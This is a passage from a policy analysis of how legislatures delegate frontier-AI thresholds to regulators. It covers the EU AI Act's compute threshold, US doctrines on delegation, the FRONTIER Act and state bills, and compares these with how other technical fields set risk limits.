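| Alert from the scientific panel | Prompts the Commission to consider a model | No veto |
| Commission guidelines | How the Commission interprets the Act | No veto |
| Code of practice | How developers can show that they comply | No veto |

The Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model is efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. The Commission applies criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's training data, number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in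 court.

Designation depends on the Commission noticing the right model. The scientific panel is meant to help by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it thinks poses systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, cited the advice of this panel of 60 experts when she defended the law's ability to keep up with new developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel can't designate a model itself, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert.

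The Commission's July 2025 guidelines have probably changed the law's reach more than any delegated act. Under them, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a company modifying another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that very few companies modifying a model will come close to the threshold.

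Both numbers help decide who has duties under the Act, and Parliament could not veto either of them. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but reflect the Commission's interpretation and will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and few companies would want to become the test case. The Commission needs a delegated act to change the threshold for systemic risk, but it can set the lower threshold, which decides whether a model counts as general-purpose, in guidelines that Parliament never votes on.

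Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters sets out safety and security measures for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that signatories would enjoy "increased trust", while other companies would probably have to answer more questions about how they comply.

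The code still has less legal force than a formal standard. Only harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give developers a legal presumption that they comply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### What has happened to 10^25

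There was already pressure to change the threshold by February 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported growing doubts about compute as a measure of capability and described the Commission as under-resourced. It listed three models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and French company Mistral's Large 2. Mistral's position may help explain why France wanted the threshold raised.

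By July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update at a meeting of the AI Board, their joint advisory body, on 18 September. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Article 52 already allows rebuttal, but only in exceptional cases, so making it easier would be a real change. Raising the threshold or easing rebuttal would reduce the number of harmless models covered, but would not help to find dangerous models below the threshold.

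In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised a report by MLex. Procedural rules for enforcement and fines came first. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, although they would guide the Commission in designating models that the threshold misses.

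Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi wrote that experts and governments had urged the Commission to do so and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

Parliament and the Council then had an opportunity to change the threshold themselves in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended many parts of the AI Act but left Article 51, Article 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. It added two delegated powers to Article 97, neither of which concerns general-purpose models, and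 did not change the terms of the power over the threshold.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It also made the Commission solely responsible for assessing whether a code is adequate, a task the Commission used to share with the AI Board, though the Commission must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion.

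In late November 2026, the European Commission's published text of *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it by December. It also does not appear to have designated a model under Annex XIII or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. It may have made unannounced decisions, since its duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets. Without the list, MEPs cannot easily tell how many models the threshold covers or which ones it misses.

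The Commission has been more active in enforcement. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The leading models were trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so the old threshold does not prevent the Commission from supervising them.

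### Caution, or a power that nobody has to use

The Commission may have left the threshold unchanged to preserve legal certainty. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the guidelines tell developers to estimate the compute for a large training run beforehand and notify the Commission if it will pass the threshold. Suppose a developer notified the Commission of a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and hired outside evaluators. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 halfway through the run, much of that expense would have been unnecessary. If it lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24, a smaller developer that had planned no such evaluations might have to arrange them mid-training.

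Caution was especially reasonable in the months around August 2026, because the Commission was about to enforce these rules for the first time and a dispute over which threshold applied could have complicated its first cases. It did complete procedural rules for cases that could end in fines, which were apparently first on its February list. The European Union gives legal certainty as one of the reasons for those procedural rules.

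Legal certainty is a better reason to give notice of a change than to avoid one. The Commission could announce a new threshold a year ahead, or apply it only to training runs that start after a certain date. There is little certainty now for developers who know that governments want a different number but don't know when it will change or whether it will rise or fall. The Commission could also publish a decision that no change is needed yet, along with its evidence, but it does not appear to have done so.

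The Commission may also have done nothing because nobody can easily make it act. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose when to adopt secondary measures if the law sets no date, and Article 51(3) sets none. Parliament can veto an act only after the Commission has adopted it. Before then, MEPs can question the commissioner or pass a resolution, but neither obliges her to propose a new threshold.

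The courts can sometimes provide a remedy when the Commission fails to act. An EU law on pesticides and similar products required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It missed the deadline, and Sweden sued with the support of Parliament and the Council. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The science was contested there too, but the law set a clear duty and a deadline. A government that sued over Article 51(3) would first have to prove that an update had become "necessary", and the Commission could answer that experts disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down.

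The two explanations are compatible, since the Commission may have had good reasons to wait until enforcement began and, without a deadline, could keep waiting afterwards. The second explanation fits the whole period better, because the Commission was already planning an update in July 2025, more than a year before it could fine anyone. The low priority it gave to the designation criteria also suggests that it had too few staff to do everything at once.

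The delay matters less because the law doesn't rely on the threshold alone. A developer with a harmless model above 10^25 floating-point operations can ask for an exception, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. But officials have to examine each case, and there will be more cases as the threshold becomes outdated. An understaffed Commission could spend more time on exceptions than it would have needed to choose a new threshold.

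Parliament and the Council share some of the responsibility for leaving the threshold unchanged, because they could have changed it themselves almost as quickly as a delegated act could. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, partly because everyone wanted to postpone other duties before they began to apply in August. For a delegated act, the period for objections alone can last up to six months. According to Bertuzzi's 2025 report, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules, and the legislators did not add it.

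## Delegation to agencies in the United States

Congress can give a federal agency the power to set an AI threshold, but neither chamber can on its own cancel the figure the agency sets. The president directs most agencies, can veto bills and doesn't need a majority in Congress to stay in office. Control over delegated legislation, which Americans call rules or regulations, therefore comes mainly from the wording of the statute and the courts that interpret it.

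Before making a rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, invite public comments and answer them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, estimates that this takes between several months and several years, and the rule takes effect at least 30 to 60 days after that. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute. Otherwise, revising a threshold every couple of months would be as hard for an American agency as for a British minister.

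### How much power Congress can delegate

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the "nondelegation doctrine" bars Congress from giving it away. Congress may still let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is easy to pass. Courts have accepted an instruction to regulate in a way that is generally fair and carries out the purposes of the Act. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935.

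The court could have tightened the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company helps it calculate the rate. A lower court had ruled that the broad delegation and the private company's role were together unconstitutional. The Supreme Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3. According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, it held that Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC's discretion. The FCC had also kept all decision-making authority, because the private company's advice was non-binding.

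The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s Reckoning for Another Day* reports that Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected the argument that Congress must set a numerical limit on every programme that raises revenue. So it would probably be constitutional for Congress to let an agency define "frontier model" without putting a FLOP figure in the statute, provided that the statute makes clear what the definition is for. Courts read a delegation in the context of the whole statute, so a list of the disasters that Congress wants to prevent might be enough.

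Congress must give more guidance to an agency with greater powers, and lower courts will probably develop this principle, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Congress could therefore give less guidance to an agency that only collects safety reports than to one that can ban a model. Justice Kavanaugh also left open whether he would decide differently for an independent agency that can make policy, according to SCOTUSblog. An AI regulator modelled on Britain's Financial Conduct Authority would therefore face more legal risk than an office inside the Commerce Department. Either could take an outside evaluator's advice on a test, but the regulator itself should adopt the test.

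Justice Gorsuch dissented. He had argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details, which resembles the EU's rule on essential elements. This is a minority view for now, but a delegated AI threshold would be much harder to defend if the Court adopted it.

### Who decides what the statute means

The other limits concern how courts read a statute. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view now matters only as far as it persuades the court.

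The Institute for Law and AI illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor". In 2010 the department defined this as a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court might instead decide which side's definition was closer to what Congress had written.

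"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor". Suppose a statute covered "the most advanced AI models" and told an agency to enforce safety duties, without expressly telling it to define the phrase. The agency might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer at 2 × 10^26 could argue that its model was two generations old and no longer among the most advanced, and a court would not have to accept the agency's view.

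Congress can avoid most of this trouble by expressly telling the agency to define the term. *Loper Bright* left such powers in place, though courts still decide how far they extend and whether the agency has used them reasonably. Justice Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. The institute thinks she probably overstated the effect, because Congress can still delegate clearly, but it expects agencies to become more cautious when their powers are only implied.

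Clear statutory wording is even more important under the "major questions doctrine". In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, holding that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Deciding which AI companies need a licence might well be such a matter.

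The institute imagines a licensing statute that lets the Commerce Department define "the set of technical conditions" for a frontier model and update them regularly. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until researchers find a way to train very capable models with little compute. It then adds a capability threshold to cover those models. A court hostile to regulation might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised a wider licensing scheme based on less objective criteria.

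If the statute lets the agency change only the FLOP figure, the power is clear but may be useless after such a breakthrough. Letting the agency define the term however it likes would cover every breakthrough, but that power is easier to challenge and leaves unelected officials to decide who is regulated. Listing the permitted measures, as subsection (3) of the illustrative British clause does, would be a reasonable compromise. The department in the institute's example would have a much stronger case if the statute had mentioned test results, though no list can include measures that researchers have not yet invented.

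### Cancelling a rule after Chadha

Congress used to control many delegated powers through one-chamber vetoes like those in Australia. One statute let the attorney general cancel a person's deportation unless either the House of Representatives or the Senate vetoed the decision. The attorney general's department allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country. In 1975 the House reversed that decision by resolution, without debate or a recorded vote.

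In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha, holding that Congress is legislating when it changes someone's legal rights. The Constitution therefore requires both chambers to pass the same text and present it to the president, who may sign or veto it. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes that the ruling threatened. He argued that without such vetoes Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control of what it delegated. Legislators face a similar choice when they set thresholds for AI regulation.

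The Congressional Review Act of 1996 complies with this ruling. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers before the rule takes effect. Members then have a limited period to propose a joint resolution disapproving it. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. If the House agrees and the president signs, the rule has no effect. The agency may not then make another rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute permits it, whereas Australia's comparable ban lasts only six months.

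A president will seldom sign a resolution against a rule his own officials made. If he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, and by the end of 2025 it had never done so for such a resolution. The Act is therefore mainly useful just after a change of president. Congress used it once before 2017, against a rule on workplace injuries, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018 and three times in 2021. In 2025 it cancelled 22 rules, more than in all previous years combined. Almost all of the 42 cancelled rules were made under the previous president. In January 2026 the House voted to cancel a mining ban in Minnesota that the Biden administration had imposed three years earlier.

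Congress could therefore easily cancel an AI threshold that a departing administration had set in its last months, but could do little about one set by the current administration. Because the ban on similar rules has no end date, developers could argue for years about whether a new threshold was too similar to the cancelled one.

The Act covers more than formal regulations. In 2018 Congress used it to cancel five-year-old guidance on car loans, because the agency had never submitted the guidance as a rule and so the time limit had not started. Congress can also pressure an agency in older ways, by questioning officials or by forbidding the agency to spend money on enforcing a rule. But a spending ban is itself legislation, so the president has to sign it.

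### Four state laws and bills

The federal cases on delegation do not control how a state legislature delegates to its own agencies. States have used this freedom to try several designs, beginning with California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to keep the law current as training became more efficient. After companies complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The capability test would have extended the bill to efficient models below the compute threshold, whereas the cost requirement exempted models above the threshold that cost $100 million or less to train.

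The final version let California's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds from 2027. If the agency made no regulation, the original thresholds stayed in force. But the agency could not change the cost figures. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law. Lowering the compute threshold would not have helped, because the law covered only models that exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds.

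California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can recommend a measure other than compute as well as a different threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues had advised.

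New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators originally based its thresholds on the cost of compute, but amended them in 2026 to match California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the Act, but the statute sets the thresholds.

| Measure | Main thresholds | Who can change them |
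|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in training costs | An agency could have changed the FLOP figure; only the legislature could have changed the cost |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature |
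| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above two levels of revenue and spending | An official may raise them; only Congress may lower them |

Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which explains the federal bill in the last row of the table, describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

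SB 53's yearly recommendation addresses a problem that arose in Brussels, where the Commission could leave its threshold unchanged without explaining why. Californian legislators will receive a public assessment each year and can amend any figure in it. However, they do not have to vote on the assessment, and a governor could veto any bill that amended a figure. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the arrangement works. A federal bill of 2024 had a similar design. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to the bill's 10^26 threshold at least every two years, based on what models could do.

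### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model would have some duties. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety continuously.

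The bill delegates most rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to make rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and which changes to a model or framework are significant enough to trigger new duties. All the rules would go through notice and comment.

The Under Secretary could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The bill would require a review at least every two years and a published decision on whether an increase was justified. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication, which should usually give Congress time to vote on it under the Congressional Review Act. The bill provides no special vote on new thresholds.

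A good argument for this one-way power is that members of Congress would decide for themselves whether to bring more companies under the law, while an official could release companies that no longer needed supervision. One forecast puts 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so some releases may well be sensible. But if training efficiency improves threefold a year, by the first two-year review developers will need only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to achieve what took 10^26 when the law passed, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about a dangerous model of that size. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out this limitation.

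The power has no upper limit either. Its criteria provide some protection, since the Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting "catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. That would probably satisfy the intelligible-principle test easily. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a "frontier model", and a model counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this definition means that no model below 10^26 FLOP can present a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but after *Loper Bright* it would not have to accept the Under Secretary's reading.

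The same definition makes it unclear what states could still do. As introduced, the bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft had a broader ban on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft harmful overall because of the ban, although he thought its safety provisions were the best yet proposed at federal level. Under the July bill, California could argue that it could still regulate models below 10^26 FLOP, because by definition they present no catastrophic risk. A developer could reply that this part of the bill refers to any "AI model". If the developer won, only Congress, and not the states or the Under Secretary, could extend these duties to efficient models.

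Private organisations would choose the tests. A company applying for a licence as a verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a way to keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would license it if the plan was adequate and revoke the licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This would let tests change much faster than rules can. However, two verifiers could use different cut-offs, and the public would have no chance to comment on either. The verifiers would also decide whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Commons committee in Britain wanted ministers to make this kind of judgement about acceptable risk. The Under Secretary could limit the verifiers' discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

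A verifier could not itself stop a model, which helps the scheme under the reasoning in *Consumers' Research*. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made fresh findings. The Secretary would have to send each order to congressional committees within three days and report on the power twice a year, but Congress would have no vote on the orders. A developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

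The bill had made little formal progress by the end of November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only its introduction and referral to two House committees, as of September. In November Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the new text, but if the final version kept this provision, a state could probably cover models below 10^26 FLOP.

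Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so her version would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring forecasts support from both parties for some AI measures but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

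### Defining the term in a statute or by rule

The Institute for Law and AI thinks legislators can use both a statutory definition and one set by rule. Congress could enact a general definition, which would have more democratic legitimacy than a rule and be harder to challenge in court. It could then let an agency add a detailed definition and keep it current, since agencies generally have more expertise and can act faster.

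American export controls on supercomputers show why someone needs the power to update technical standards. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

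President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI closely resembled the institute's two-part design. It described "dual-use foundation models" in general terms, by their ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make weapons. It also told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the temporary thresholds stayed in place for the full 15 months or so that the order was in force.

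That experience weakens the argument that agencies will update definitions quickly, though the department had little time to do so. It also supports the argument for putting the basic scheme in law, since a new president could not have repealed a statute on his first day.

None of the later designs fully follows the institute's advice, because none lets an agency update both the threshold and what it measures. Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of compute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If training became cheaper, capable systems would gradually fall outside this bill's scope too.

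Legislators may be reluctant to delegate more because companies object to rules that could later reach them, as they did to the capability test in SB 1047. Some of that reluctance is justified. An official with power over both the threshold and what it measures could greatly enlarge the group of regulated companies, and the president could veto a resolution under the Congressional Review Act to overturn that decision. A British minister would need both Houses to approve the change under the affirmative procedure. Congress could similarly require both chambers and the president to approve a lower threshold before it took effect. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because it is the ordinary procedure for making a law. But Congress would then have to act each time the threshold was lowered, which delegation was supposed to avoid.

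The institute also discusses defining frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American law already treats chemicals this way. A company needs permission to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning one not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, an AI model could leave the frontier category once officials understood its capabilities and risks, without anyone revising a FLOP threshold. Officials would still have to decide when they understood a model well enough, and a developer whose model they kept in the category would have good reason to ask a court what Congress meant by "understood".

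## How far the comparison with other technical regulation holds

People who want an AI regulator often compare AI with medicines. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned regulators in February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti said that the drug industry was capable of enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The committee later proposed prior approval for high-risk AI systems, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Such approval would resemble the licensing of medicines.

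Members of Parliament don't vote on whether a new cancer drug is safe enough, and they vote on few of the numbers used in other technical regulation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes a list of limits for dust and fumes at work, and the regulations adopt that list as HSE updates it, so HSE can tighten a limit without a vote in either House. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. That figure comes from official guidance, while the regulation requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable". An AI threshold that needed the approval of both Houses would be under closer parliamentary control than any of these. On this view, AI regulation needs good staff and good tests,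 but it doesn't need a new constitutional idea.

### Five conditions that make delegation easy to control

The comparison is persuasive only if delegation works in these fields for reasons that also apply to AI. Five conditions make it easier for a legislature to hand over a number and still keep control:

- Experts agree on a unit of measurement.
- They know how the measure relates to harm.
- The regulator can observe for itself whether firms comply.
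- Errors are limited or reversible.
- The technology changes more slowly than the rules can.

| Field | Agreed unit | Known relation to harm | Compliance visible to regulator | Errors limited or reversible | Change slower than rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Failures per flight-hour | Yes, from accident records | Mostly, with manufacturers' help | Partly: authorities can ground a fleet | Yes |
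| Medicines | Outcomes per patient | Mostly, from trials | Mostly, though companies run the trials | Partly: regulators can withdraw a drug | Yes |
| Workplace exposure limits | Usually milligrams per cubic metre of air | Often, from studies of workers | Yes, by sampling the air | Partly: few people affected, but disease may be permanent | Yes |
| UK carbon budgets | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Roughly | Yes, from national statistics | Partly: later cuts can compensate | Yes |
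| Frontier AI | Only for compute, and without a standard method | No | Only with developers' help | Sometimes | No |

Aviation comes close to meeting all five. Regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The 100 was a guess, but if it was badly wrong, regulators would find out from later accidents and could ground the aircraft.

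Medicines are harder to assess. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so a difference in outcomes is good evidence of what the drug does. But if a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of showing no cases. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Withdrawing a drug does not undo the harm it has caused, such as the severe birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide around 1960. Professor Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that modern drug regulation grew out of that disaster, and that medical innovation has to move gradually because the damage can be irreversible.

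Workplace exposure limits are the easiest to enforce. A worker wears a small air pump during a shift, a laboratory analyses what it collects, and an inspector can repeat the measurement. Silica dust damages lungs in the same way as it did fifty years ago, so an old limit may be too lax but still applies to the right hazard. Science still does not fully determine the limit. When the United States lowered its silica limit to 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre in 2016, Britain kept its limit at 0.1. Both governments could read the same research, so the difference probably reflects their views on cost, practicality and acceptable risk.

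A carbon budget is a legal limit on the UK's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. How much harm a given amount of emissions will cause is less certain, but scientists can put limits on the uncertainty. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by between 0.27 and 0.63 °C. The climate also changes slowly enough for Parliament to set budgets years ahead. In 2026 it approved the budget for 2038 to 2042.

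### Frontier AI under the same conditions

The comparison is weakest on how measurements relate to harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts a chemical spill, which is closely tied to the illness it causes, with AI risks, which may be tied to capabilities or fields of knowledge. A capability leads to harm only if someone uses it or the model acts on it, and other defences also fail. If DNA suppliers stopped checking their customers, a model would become more dangerous even though its virology score stayed the same. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise capability thresholds for often leaving out the people who might misuse a model and other outside circumstances.

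Accident records are of little use to AI regulators so far. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may reflect how much publicity incidents receive more than how likely or severe they are. The worst harms have not happened, so regulators cannot base standards on their frequency, as aviation regulators did with accidents. Many safeguards are new, so there is also little evidence of how well they work. A regulator could confirm that a developer had installed a filter against dangerous requests without knowing how many would get through.

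Test scores depend on the set-up, and there is also no agreed baseline for measuring AI risk. Developers often measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can grow about 2.6-fold over ten models, even though each one passes. European transport regulation avoids this by requiring a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art.

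The comparison fits some AI harms much better than others. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the understanding of current AI risks was "mature". He said there was less evidence for extreme risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure. A regulator can count how many men and women a recruitment program rejects, and an employer can stop using the program. The comparison therefore supports ordinary delegated standards for recruitment software better than it supports a threshold for help with biological weapons.

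Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. A commission on AI in British healthcare recommended staged rollout and continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). This would work well for a tool that misreads scans, because hospitals could notice the early mistakes, but less well for a model that helped someone make a weapon, because the first visible sign might be an attack.

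### A limit that the evidence does not settle

In a hypothetical example, society sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of disaster it will accept from a model. Experts estimate that a new model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, or from a tenth of the limit to 100 times the limit. The official deciding whether to allow the model could reasonably compare any of several figures with the limit.

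| Figure the official uses | Yearly chance of disaster | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Allow |
| Middle of the range, counted in powers of ten | About 1 in 3,200 | Block |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | Block |

The official cannot tell from the experts' findings which row to use, so she has to decide which of two mistakes would be worse. If she allows the model and the true chance is 1 in 100, the chance of a disaster over ten years is almost 10%, rather than the roughly 0.1% society had agreed to. If she blocks it and the true chance is 1 in 100,000, people lose the model's benefits even though its risk was well within the limit.

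Averaging the estimates might seem to avoid this choice. If the true chance is at one end of the range or the other, the average stays within the limit only if the official is at least 99.1% sure that the lower figure is right:

0.991 × 1/100,000 + 0.009 × 1/100 ≈ 1/10,000

This is a good argument for caution, because few people could honestly be that sure. But one expert might be 90% sure and another 99.9%, and the evidence does not show which is right. Someone also has to decide whether to rely on an average of the estimates, or whether the public deserves protection against the highest one.

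A test threshold hides the same choice. A model might reach the 1 in 10,000 limit at a test score of 30 on the pessimistic estimates and at 70 on the optimistic ones. A regulation that set the threshold at 50 would look purely technical, but whoever chose that number would also have decided how much risk to accept, and an MP reading the regulation could not tell how much that was.

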